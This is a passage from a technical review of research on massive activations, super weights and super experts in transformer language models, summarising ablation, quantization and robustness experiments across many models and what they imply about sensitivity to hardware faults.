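The result applies to the hidden state, not to every large number in a transformer. Queries and keys inside the attention block also contain unusually large values, and *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) argues that these help the model use information from its input. Disrupting them raised perplexity sharply in three models, while disrupting other values had little effect. But a rise in perplexity isn't enough to show this, because zeroing a constant in LLaMA2-7B also raises it sharply.

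### How constant the values are

Massive activations vary somewhat from text to text, but much less in proportion to their size than ordinary activations do. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. Both deviations are about 5.5 percent of the size of the average. In LLaMA2-13B they are only about 1 percent. An ordinary activation at one typical position in LLaMA2-7B averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

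Chen and colleagues found that normalization removes most of this variation. If both large values grow by 5.5 percent, so does the divisor, and the normalized vector stays practically the same. In LLaMA-2-7B, the normalized entries for a token with massive activations had a variance of about 0.0001 across texts, compared with about 1 for ordinary tokens. The whole normalized vector therefore stays constant, and a model can have several such vectors for different kinds of token.

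They used this to run a stricter test. From 64 sample texts, they computed the average key and value vectors of the tokens with massive activations. They then removed the massive activations and inserted these averages in each later layer where the massive activations would have persisted. At full precision, LLaMA-2-7B's average accuracy on eight tests stayed at 62.44 percent, and its perplexity rose only from 5.47 to 5.48. Mistral-7B's average accuracy fell from 66.89 to 65.84 percent. Other tokens can receive information from a token only through its keys and values, so inserting the averages holds constant nearly everything that the tokens with massive activations could pass to the rest of the text.

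The position of a massive activation can still depend on the text. In LLaMA2-7B, one pair appears at the first full stop or newline, wherever that falls. Both experiments replaced only the values, not the positions, so they show that the size is constant but don't show that the model could work without choosing the right token.

The work on 8-bit compression left open whether small errors in large products do much harm, and these results partly answer that question. LLaMA2-7B normally works with massive activations that vary by about 5 percent, so it can evidently tolerate errors of that size when the large values shift together. An error in just one of them would change the normalized vector only slightly. If the activation of 2,557 grew by 10 percent and the one of −1,507 stayed the same, the normalized values would move from 55.1 and −32.5 to 56.4 and −30.2. Neither experiment tested errors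 between these small shifts and complete removal, so the results don't show how large an error has to be before the model fails.

### Models that can do without them

Sun and colleagues ran their language-model interventions only on the two LLaMA2 models. Owen and colleagues extended them to 18 models and found massive activations in all but OLMo-2-7B. They also placed a special start marker before each text, as developers usually do in training. The original experiments left it out. The table gives perplexity on WikiText before and after Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations at the layer where the activations first appear.

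| Model | Before | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
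| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | about 3 × 10²⁴ |

Perplexity rose by at most 11 percent in eight of the 17 models and by a factor of 10 to 25 in three. The other six collapsed. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B did far worse than guessing uniformly over all tokens.

Setting the values to their averages left perplexity almost unchanged in all 17 models. In nine of them, zeroing the values had a larger effect, which is evidence that those models need the values as constants. In the other eight, zeroing also barely changed perplexity, so the averaging result is weak evidence about what the values do.

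Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which group a model will fall into. All six models that collapsed have a gated feed-forward block like Llama's, but so do four of the eight that were hardly affected. Size doesn't predict the outcome either, since Gemma-3-4B got much worse while the smaller and larger Gemma-3 models did not. They noticed that models tend to depend more on massive activations that rise quickly in the first layers, stay flat and then fall quickly at the end, as in LLaMA-2-7B. In Falcon-2-11B, which lost little, the values rise in several steps. Because the researchers zeroed the values only once, later layers in such a model may have restored part of what was missing, in which case the test understates how much the model depends on them.

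Without the start marker, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had no massive activations and predicted text much worse. Removing the marker raised Gemma-2-9B's perplexity from 6.38 to 123, but keeping the marker and zeroing the massive activations raised it only to 7.09. That model must therefore also depend on the marker for some other reason.

Owen and colleagues also found massive activations at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models, so they are not limited to low-meaning tokens. In Gemma-3, the values can exceed about 65,500, the largest number fp16 can represent. They then become infinity and disrupt the computation, even when the hardware has no fault.

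Several newer models, such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, are hybrids that alternate between full attention and linear attention. Full attention compares each token with all earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation for long texts, while linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 12 public hybrids with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including some that use a related mechanism in place of linear attention. The massive activations peaked just before the full-attention layers.

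How well massive activations persist from layer to layer depends on how much full attention a model has. In research models with 1.3 billion parameters and one full-attention layer in every 12, the values in the layers between two peaks were on average only 7 to 27 percent of the peak value. With one full-attention layer in every three, they were 78 to 93 percent, which is closer to the flat plateau in Llama.

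Su and colleagues then deleted the four largest values at the input to every full-attention layer in six hybrid research models. Average accuracy on 11 tests fell by 22 to 64 percent of its normal level. Deleting the values at every such layer is harsher than zeroing them once, because the model cannot restore them before they are needed. The results show that hybrids can depend on these values too, but not whether a constant would work equally well in their place.

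### Massive activations and adversarial robustness

Training might produce massive activations because they make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues tested this idea with adversarial perturbations, small changes chosen to make a model give a different answer (*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, 2026). They perturbed images and, for language models, the vectors that represent the input tokens. In one experiment they set the massive activations to zero, but they did not apply adversarial perturbations to them.

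Their explanation starts from ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron whose input is close to zero can switch on or off after a tiny change. For a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the distance between a hidden state $x$ and the switching point is

$$\frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|}$$

If a neuron's ordinary inputs add up to 0.3, a change of −0.4 switches it off. A massive activation of 1,000 with a weight of 0.01 would add 10, raising the sum to 10.3, so the same change would leave the neuron on.

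Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough activation keeps every neuron away from its switching point if it dominates the hidden state and every neuron's weight on it is large enough. Their proof leaves out attention and normalization. Omitting normalization matters for Llama models because RMSNorm limits every entry in a 4,096-entry vector to a magnitude of 64 before the learned gain, however large the entry was.

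To look for the effect in practice, the researchers trained several small networks on images and on Shakespeare's plays, and examined checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia, a family of open language models. Large activations and resistance to adversarial perturbations emerged together during training. The researchers then zeroed the largest activations in three trained models and measured consistency, the share of predictions, correct or not, that an attack did not change.

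| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Consistency under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | None | 71.9% | 39.8% |
| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% |
| | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| Small GPT (Shakespeare) | None | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% |
| | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% |
| | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% |

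Removing the largest activations made the predictions of all three models easier to change. It also made the models less accurate, and a damaged model's predictions may change more readily because it assigns them lower probabilities. More direct evidence of a protective effect comes from a small network that recognises handwritten digits. When the researchers reduced its largest activation to 66 percent, 33 percent and then zero, the points where its prediction switched moved back towards the data. Any protection in Pythia-160M is weak, since the attack changed more than 93 percent of the intact model's predictions.

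It is also doubtful whether these are the values Sun and colleagues described. In Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, Fahradyan and colleagues found large activations at every token, which is closer to an outlier feature. In the digit network, the positions of the large values depended on which digit the image showed, so they carried information about the input. The researchers did not test LLaMA2, where the evidence for a few indispensable constants is strongest.

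If the mechanism does work in such models, massive activations would make small errors in ordinary values less harmful, but losing a massive activation could still ruin the output. The adversarial experiments changed only the input, so testing this would require introducing faults into the computation itself.

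## Super weights: single parameters whose removal ruins the text

Many models produce their massive activations in one or two early layers, and in some of them a single stored number causes most of the effect. Yu and colleagues (2024) named such a number a super weight and the massive activation it produces a super activation. Most of the models they examined had three or fewer super weights, and none had more than six.

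An error in a super weight would last longer than an error in a massive activation, because a stored weight stays wrong until someone reloads the model.

### How one weight produces a massive activation

All the super weights that Yu and colleagues found are in the down projection. In Llama-7B, which belongs to the first generation of Llama models, this matrix turns a wide vector $z$ of 11,008 entries into an update of 4,096 entries. Entry $j$ of the update is

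$$y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\,z_k$$

This sum usually consists of thousands of small products that partly cancel. If 11,007 products each have a size of about 0.001 and random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1. If the one remaining product multiplies an input of 500 by a weight of 2, it contributes 1,000, which is nearly the whole sum. The layer then adds the result to the hidden state.

A super weight is the same for every token, so it produces a super activation only at tokens where its input is also large. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, observed this in the second layer of LLaMA2-7B, where entry 7890 of the wide vector became very large for the first token and stayed small for the tokens after it.

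The same entry appears in Yu and colleagues' list of super weights. They place LLaMA2-7B's only super weight in the second layer, where it multiplies entry 7890 and adds the product to dimension 2533 of the hidden state. Sun and colleagues had found massive activations in two dimensions, including 2533, and these first appear in the output of layer 2. The findings also match for LLaMA2-13B. Its super weight is in the fourth layer and feeds dimension 4743, one of that model's two dimensions with massive activations, and those activations appear at layer 4.

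Li and colleagues also found these coordinates, while investigating why the first token receives so much attention. They looked for entries of the wide vector with unusually large gate and up weights. Because studies with different aims and methods found the same coordinates, the super weight is unlikely to be an artefact of one search procedure.

The super weight doesn't account for all of LLaMA2-7B's massive activations, because one weight feeds only one dimension and the model also has massive activations in dimension 1415. Li and colleagues found that most of the down-projection weights attached to entry 7890 are close to zero, but a few are large. The same entry may therefore feed both dimensions through different weights. Sun and colleagues (2026) trace massive activations to one or two whole blocks rather than to single weights.

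### Removing one weight from Llama-7B

The main experiment compares removing the super weight with removing the 7,000 largest other weights. Yu and colleagues also removed the super weight but restored the super activation at the layer where it first appears.

| Change to Llama-7B | Mean accuracy, seven tests | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 73.51% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
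| Super weight removed | 35.14% | 0.52% | 1,211 | 764 |
| 7,000 largest other weights removed | 69.22% | 69.88% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight removed, super activation restored | 50.09% | 12.79% | 721 | 476 |

Removing the super weight lowered accuracy by 35 points. Removing the 7,000 weights in the comparison group lowered it by 0.89 points, or about 0.0001 points per weight. By this measure, the super weight had roughly 275,000 times the effect of an average weight in that group.

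This is a stronger control than those in the experiments on outlier features and massive activations. Those experiments compared zeroing very large values with zeroing small ones, so the size of the change could explain part of the difference. Here some of the 7,000 weights are larger than the super weight, and removing them still did little harm. A weight's size is evidently a poor guide to its importance, because a large weight contributes little if it is always multiplied by small inputs.

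### Restoring the super activation

Yu and colleagues report that restoring the super activation after removing the super weight recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the super weight also affects the model in other ways.

That figure may be too high. With the super activation restored, the model scored 56.93 percent on HellaSwag and 70.01 percent on WinoGrande, matching the intact model to the second decimal place. On the other five tests, it remained between 11 and 61 points below the intact model. A copying error in the table seems more likely than two exact matches. Without those two tests, the recovery is about 31 percent. It is even smaller when measured by perplexity, which fell from 1,211 to 721. That is still too high for the model to write usable text, and on a logarithmic scale it is only about a tenth of the way back to the intact model's 5.67.

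The super weight must therefore affect the output in some other way too. Yu and colleagues point out that it contributes to the same dimension at every token, while the restored super activation is a single value. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations also occur at the first full stop or newline. If Llama-7B behaves the same way, restoring one value would leave others too small. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

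This is consistent with the finding that LLaMA2-7B works normally when researchers overwrite its massive activations with averages, because all the weights were intact in that experiment and every other token received its usual contribution from the super weight. Together, the two results suggest that guarding the super activation would not be enough to protect a model whose super weight is wrong. A test that corrupts one activation may also understate the harm from corrupting the weight that produces it.

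The collapse is also harder to explain through the super activation alone because removing the super weight from Llama-7B left a quarter of that activation in place. Suppose a token has one value of 1,000 and the other 4,095 have a root mean square of 0.3. RMSNorm reduces the large value to about 64. If the large value falls to 250, RMSNorm still reduces it to about 64, and the other normalized values become roughly four times as large as before, with a root mean square still below 0.1. With only one dominant value, the next block would therefore receive a fairly similar vector for that token. The effect could be greater in a model with two massive activations, where shrinking one changes the ratio between them.

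### What the model predicts without its super weight

Yu and colleagues also found that removing Llama-7B's super weight shifts its predictions towards common words and punctuation. Across 500 prompts from LAMBADA, "the" became about twice as likely, the full stop about five times and the comma about ten times as likely, while words with more specific meanings became less likely. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9.0 percent. Yu and colleagues found a similar shift in Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B.

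They conclude that super weights suppress stopwords, the very common words and punctuation marks that carry little meaning. A simpler explanation is that almost any severe damage might raise the probability of common words, because a model that can no longer use the context can rely on little except how common each word is. BERT also guessed common words too often after Puccetti and colleagues removed its two outlier dimensions. To show that suppressing stopwords is a specific function of the super weight, researchers would have to compare its removal with equally severe damage elsewhere in the model.

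Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3. Each of the four models for which they list scores became slightly more accurate at some factor above 1. Llama-7B's average accuracy rose from 70.12 to 70.51 percent, and Mistral-7B's from 74.05 to 74.09. They chose each factor because it gave the best average on these same tests, so gains this small could be due to chance.

The more important result for hardware is that moderately enlarging the super weight did no harm. Normalization may explain this, because RMSNorm already leaves the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B close to the maximum of 64. Enlarging the weight can therefore raise the normalized value only a little, whereas setting it to zero removes most of the activation's contribution. The test doesn't cover a flipped exponent bit, which can multiply a weight by far more than 3.

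Some compression methods had protected super weights before anyone named them. AWQ, which enlarges important groups of weights before rounding them, scales up Llama-7B's super weight by a factor of 12. SqueezeLLM keeps the most extreme 0.05 percent of weights in 16-bit format, and Yu and colleagues confirmed that these include the super weights. They then tried a much simpler approach, in which they rounded weights and activations to 8 bits but exempted the super activation:

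| Model | Perplexity at full precision | 8-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding, super activation exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 |
| OLMo-1B | 10.12 | 10.79 | 10.23 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 |

On WikiText-2, exempting one value from rounding recovered most of the lost quality in three of the models but made almost no difference in Mistral-7B. Yu and colleagues suspect that Mistral's learned normalization weights already shrink the super activation. As in LLM.int8(), the exemption also gives all the other values a finer rounding step, so the improvement doesn't show that the super activation itself needs high precision.

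### Super weights in other models

Yu and colleagues list super weights for nine models in the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi families. One is in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, although they describe super weights as always lying in an early layer. When a model has several super weights, they tend to contribute to the same dimension of the hidden state. This is true of all four in OLMo-7B and all three in Llama-30B, even though they are in different layers.

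The chat versions of LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B have their super weights at the same positions as the original models, so further training on instructions evidently doesn't move them. Many developers build products on the same few open models, so those products could share a weakness at one position.

Apple's own summary of the research leaves open how common super weights are in other architectures and how training produces them. In July 2026, researchers at Amazon Web Services published a wider test in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They set weights to zero in ten models. For five of these they used positions that they attribute to Yu and colleagues:

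| Model | Weights removed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy | WinoGrande accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% | 61.6% → 49.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% | 67.5% → 62.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% | 73.5% → 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% | 75.3% → 49.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% | 73.9% → 48.2% |

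Guessing would score about 25 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 50 percent on WinoGrande. Perplexity collapsed in all five models, which is good evidence that the Llama-7B result was not peculiar to that model. Llama-3-8B is a less straightforward confirmation because neither Yu and colleagues' paper nor Apple's summary lists it, so the origin of its three positions is unclear.

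OLMo-7B still answered 60.5 percent of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, although its perplexity had risen more than 4,000-fold. Multiple-choice scoring can hide such damage because the right answer can still score highest when the model gives every option a low probability. The Amazon researchers also attribute the smaller drop to the model's greater capacity, but Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are at least as large, and their accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The researchers removed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for OLMo-7B, and the remaining two may have preserved some of its accuracy.

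#### The same positions in 1,000 texts

Yu and colleagues find super weights by running one prompt and looking for a down projection with both an extremely large input and an extremely large output. One prompt could be unrepresentative, so *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, a paper from Amazon researchers, runs OLMo-1B on 1,000 samples from WikiText-2 and records which weights produce the largest spikes in each. It found 58 different weight positions. Nine of them appeared in all 1,000 samples, and the next most frequent appeared in only 63 percent.

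The sharp gap suggests that the nine recurring positions are a fixed property of the trained model, but it does not show that the model needs all nine. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, and the removal test used two. The nine positions lie in layers 1 to 12 of a 16-layer model, so some are well past the early layers where super weights usually are. To find out how many are critical, researchers would have to remove each one separately.

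#### Five models that lost nothing

The remaining five models were Gemma-2-9B-it, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. The Amazon researchers removed the two largest down-projection weights from each model, and neither perplexity nor accuracy changed noticeably. The largest weights in the Qwen model had a magnitude of 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so the weights that could be removed harmlessly were not unusually small.

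This experiment can't establish the paper's conclusion that removing super weights does not damage all language models. It selected weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues select them by the activations they produce. Removing thousands of the largest weights also did little harm in Llama-7B, which does have a super weight. A search by size could therefore miss a super weight in any of the five models. The researchers acknowledge that the activation-based method may find critical positions that theirs misses.

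Other evidence suggests that at least two of the five models have fragile points, since both Llama-3.2 models collapsed when Owen and colleagues zeroed their massive activations. Some set of weights has to produce those activations, but removing the largest weights doesn't show whether a single weight does so, as in Llama-7B, or many weights together.

#### Training only the most important weights

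The Amazon researchers also tried to adapt OLMo-1B to ARC-Easy by training selected weights and freezing the rest. Training 100 to 8,192 of the weights they identified as super weights lowered accuracy from about 61 percent to about 25 percent, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy to 64 percent, although they ran this comparison only once. LoRA, a common method that adjusts whole matrices in a coordinated way, reached 67 percent.

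The directly trained weights changed by only 8 percent on average, and the largest change was 31 percent. These changes are far less drastic than setting the weights to zero, which suggests that moderate errors can ruin a model if they affect enough large weights in harmful directions. The experiment is weaker evidence about super weights in the strict sense. Yu and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the trained weights must be other weights, and the experiment doesn't show which of the trained weights caused the collapse.

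### Super experts in mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are now mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of a single one. A small component, the router, selects a few experts for each token, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by the router's scores. This saves computation because most experts are idle for any one token. One might also expect this design to make the model less dependent on any single part.

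*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that these models depend heavily on a few experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, and the three that matter most are in layers 1, 2 and 3. The largest outputs of their down projections were 744, 540 and 430, and no other expert in the layers where massive activations form came close. These outputs build up the massive activations step by step, and switching off all three experts made the massive activations disappear.

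A super expert is an expert that meets three conditions. Its largest down-projection output must be above the 99.5th percentile for all experts in the model, that output must be more than a tenth of the overall maximum, and the expert must be in a layer where massive activations form. The last condition excludes experts in the final layers, some of which also have extreme outputs but don't contribute to massive activations. The same experts met the definition on ordinary web text, Chinese exam questions, maths problems and programming tasks. Further training of the base model also didn't change which experts met the definition.

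To measure their importance, Su and colleagues made the program skip the super experts whenever the router selected them:

| Model | Super experts | All experts | Mean score | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 256 | 67.8% → 49.4% | 3.84 → 6.23 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 1,782 | 60.3% → 43.9% | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering directly | 3 | 6,144 | 70.2% → 55.0% | 8.70 → 59.86 |
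| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first | 3 | 6,144 | 69.4% → 4.0% | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning first | 10 | 15,677 | 75.6% → 1.8% | 3.33 → 5.18 |

Skipping the same number of random experts had almost no effect, even when they came from the same layers as the super experts. In DeepSeek-R1, for example, the mean score stayed at 75.5 percent.

The reasoning models took harder tests, mostly competition maths, graduate-level science and programming, so their scores are not directly comparable with the rest of the table. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, which would normally suggest a worse but usable model, yet its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 97.6 to 4.0 percent. OLMo-7B showed the reverse, with a very poor perplexity but a fairly good multiple-choice score.

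The difference probably comes from how each test works. A perplexity test gives the model the correct preceding text at every step. To solve a maths problem, the model continues from its own output for thousands of tokens, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. Su and colleagues found that the damaged models repeated themselves in nearly every MATH-500 answer until they reached the length limit. Measuring only perplexity could therefore seriously understate what a hardware fault does to a reasoning model.

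A super expert is a much larger target than a super weight. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on the AI company Ceramic's blog, Wesel (2025) calculates that the three super experts in Qwen3 contain roughly 14 million parameters, about 0.046 percent of the model's weights. Wesel therefore used a version of Yu and colleagues' method to search for single super weights inside the experts, and found critical weights in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Setting only those weights to zero made Qwen3 produce strings of asterisks and repeated words.

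Wesel generated the sample texts at a temperature of 2.0, which makes unlikely tokens much more probable than usual, so they call for some caution. The intact model still wrote sensible answers at that setting. At ordinary settings, the damaged model often ended its reply immediately instead of producing gibberish. It also scored above chance on 570 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

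Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention although they carry little information, survive these removals. Yu and colleagues found that the sinks remained after they removed super weights. In Qwen3, however, attention to the first token fell by around 90 percent in many layers when Su and colleagues removed the super experts, and Wesel observed that removing only the super weights also reduced it. The results may differ because different amounts of the massive activation survived. A quarter of it remained in Llama-7B, and normalization can make that quarter look much like the full activation, whereas removing the super experts from Qwen3 left none of it.

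### Are newer models harder to break?

Wesel argues that they are, because many recent models use a mixture of experts. All the mixture-of-experts models in the blog's sample had activation spikes that pointed to possible super weights. Removing those weights stopped only Qwen3 from writing coherent text, while three other models continued to write normally.

Wesel suggests that training spreads influence across the experts. Developers usually add a penalty that stops the router from sending too many tokens to the same expert, and each weight is updated less often than in an ordinary model. Qwen3's developers calculated this penalty over a larger batch of text, which lets experts specialise more, and Wesel thinks this could explain why Qwen3 is the exception. The optimizer may also matter, since Moonlight, one of the unaffected models, was trained with Muon, which tends to produce fewer outliers.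 Wesel tested neither explanation because that would require expensive training runs.

Su and colleagues' results count against the idea that balancing the experts prevents concentration. Mixtral depends heavily on one expert out of 256, and DeepSeek-R1 on ten out of 15,677. A model can apparently have a critical expert without having a critical single weight. Wesel's search may also have missed something, because the activation spikes remained after the suspected weights were removed. According to the blog, the spikes may originate outside the down projection.

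Wesel also found that some spikes appeared only with Yu and colleagues' demonstration prompt and vanished in an average over 100 varied prompts. In OLMo-1B, by contrast, nine positions recurred in all 1,000 samples. A single prompt may be enough to find the super weights of an ordinary model, but it may give false candidates in a mixture of experts because the router sends different texts through different weights.

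The evidence shows no clear trend with model age. Llama-3-8B, from 2024, collapsed after three weights were removed, and so did Qwen3, from 2025. When Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations in Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4, performance barely dropped, so those two models are unlikely to have a super weight like Llama-7B's. But Gemma-3-4B, released with the 12-billion-parameter version, did much worse in the same test.

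## How massive activations form and why attention depends on them

A super weight produces a massive activation only at tokens where its input is large, so the cause must lie in the vector that enters the feed-forward block. Sun and colleagues (2026) traced the process in Llama and Qwen models, from the ordinary values that enter an early layer to the attention patterns in later ones. A different Sun was first author of the 2024 paper that named massive activations.

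In the 2026 account, an early feed-forward block greatly amplifies any token vector that points in one particular direction. The hidden state carries the result through the middle layers, and normalization makes all the amplified vectors nearly identical. Many attention heads then give these tokens most of their attention.

### A feed-forward block that squares its input

For a normalized input $h$, entry $i$ of the gate vector is a dot product $g_i \cdot h$, and entry $i$ of the up vector is another, $u_i \cdot h$. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, so where the gate value is large and positive, the block in effect multiplies the two dot products. Dimension $k$ of the update is then

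$$y_k \approx \sum_i W_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot h)(u_i \cdot h)$$

where $W_{ki}$ is the down-projection weight from entry $i$ to dimension $k$. In LLaMA2-7B, the dimensions with massive activations have a few unusually large weights $W_{ki}$, and for those entries $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in almost the same direction. Multiplying two dot products with the same direction gives a square, so the sum reduces to

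$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

Here $s$ is the shared direction, a vector of length 1, and $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the block amplifies it in dimension $k$.

A made-up example shows how sharply this separates tokens. Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions, all RMSNorm gains are 1, and $\lambda_k$ is 2.5. RMSNorm then gives $h$ a length of 64. A token whose vector is at 60 degrees to $s$ has $s \cdot h = 32$ and receives $2.5 \times 32^2 = 2{,}560$. A token whose vector points in a random direction typically has $s \cdot h$ of about 1 and receives about 2.5.

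All the dimensions with massive activations share nearly the same direction $s$, so their values appear together and keep a fixed ratio. If a second dimension has a $\lambda_k$ of −1.5, its value is −1,536 whenever the first is 2,560, and a token better aligned with $s$ enlarges both by the same factor.

The evidence for this step is mostly correlational. Sun and colleagues measured activations and analysed weights, and found exceptionally strong amplification only in the blocks that create or later cancel massive activations. The super weight experiments tested one part of the step causally. Removing a single large $W_{ki}$ from Llama-7B cut the massive activation to about a quarter of its original size.

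#### Why it is usually the first token

Almost any token develops massive activations if it comes first in the sequence. Sun and colleagues tested every token in the vocabulary in the first position, and 31,887 of LLaMA2-7B's 32,000 tokens developed them. In all seven models, more than 98 percent of tokens did. The same tokens rarely developed massive activations in later positions. Most exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training.

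The attention block before the feed-forward block causes this. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token always gives itself an attention weight of 1, whatever its query and key are. Its attention update is therefore the same linear function of its own vector in every text, and this update moves the vector towards $s$.

Full stops and newlines can follow a similar path, because in several early heads each one attends mostly to itself. If this were the whole explanation, every full stop would have massive activations, but in LLaMA2-7B only the first one does. Later full stops may attend partly to the first, which would move them away from $s$.

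The values that the middle blocks add to the affected dimensions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. One or a few late blocks then cancel the massive activations by writing values of about the same size and opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 31 does this.

### One direction, one channel or one layer?

The quadratic formula assumes that SiLU leaves the gate vector almost unchanged. Mao and colleagues tested this in six models by comparing the first token's gate vector before and after SiLU in the block that creates the massive activations. If SiLU changed nothing, both numbers in the table would be 1.

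| Model | Cosine similarity | Length after SiLU, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

They conclude that the assumption roughly holds only for LLaMA-2-7B. Their own explanation starts from a single channel of the block's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is channel 894, which had a value of 8.8 for the first token of a random sequence and between −0.8 and 1.1 for the other tokens. The first token's other channels were all below 2 in magnitude.

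To test whether the channel matters, Mao and colleagues fed the block random vectors. The output had massive activations when they moved the largest value into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or 1742. This is causal evidence about the block in isolation, although the vectors are unlike those it receives from real text.

Their theory still leads to a square. If the channel's value $x$ is large, the gate passes the entries where $x$ times the gate weight is positive and nearly switches off the rest. For a gate weight of 0.5 and an $x$ of 8.8, SiLU turns 4.4 into 4.35, but with a gate weight of −0.5 it turns −4.4 into −0.05. The surviving gate values grow in proportion to $x$, and so do the up values they multiply. The update therefore approaches

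$$y \approx x^2\,y^*$$

where $y^*$ is a fixed vector that depends only on the weights.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. SiLU can change most of the gate vector without affecting the massive activation, as long as it doesn't change the few entries that determine it. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one column of the down projection accounts for 99.98 percent of the squared coefficients that determine $y^*$, so only one entry has to pass through SiLU unchanged. A single channel is also a direction along a coordinate axis. The results of Mao and colleagues weaken the claim that the whole gate acts as an identity, but support the claim of quadratic growth.

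They also suggest why a single super weight does not account for all the massive activations, which the super weight studies left unexplained. In LLaMA2-7B, the decisive columns belong to entries 7890 and 10411 of the wide vector, and the super weight multiplies entry 7890. Each column points in nearly the same direction as the block's output for the first token, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. A column that fed only the larger of this model's two massive dimensions could reach a similarity of at most about 0.86. Entry 7890 therefore almost certainly feeds both dimensions, while the super weight connects it to only one.

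*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* attributes the jump to the feed-forward block in one layer and the RMSNorm before it. Removing that RMSNorm from Qwen3-4B made the massive activations much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large values still emerged in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. These causal tests suggest that the feed-forward block mainly makes the values large and lasting.

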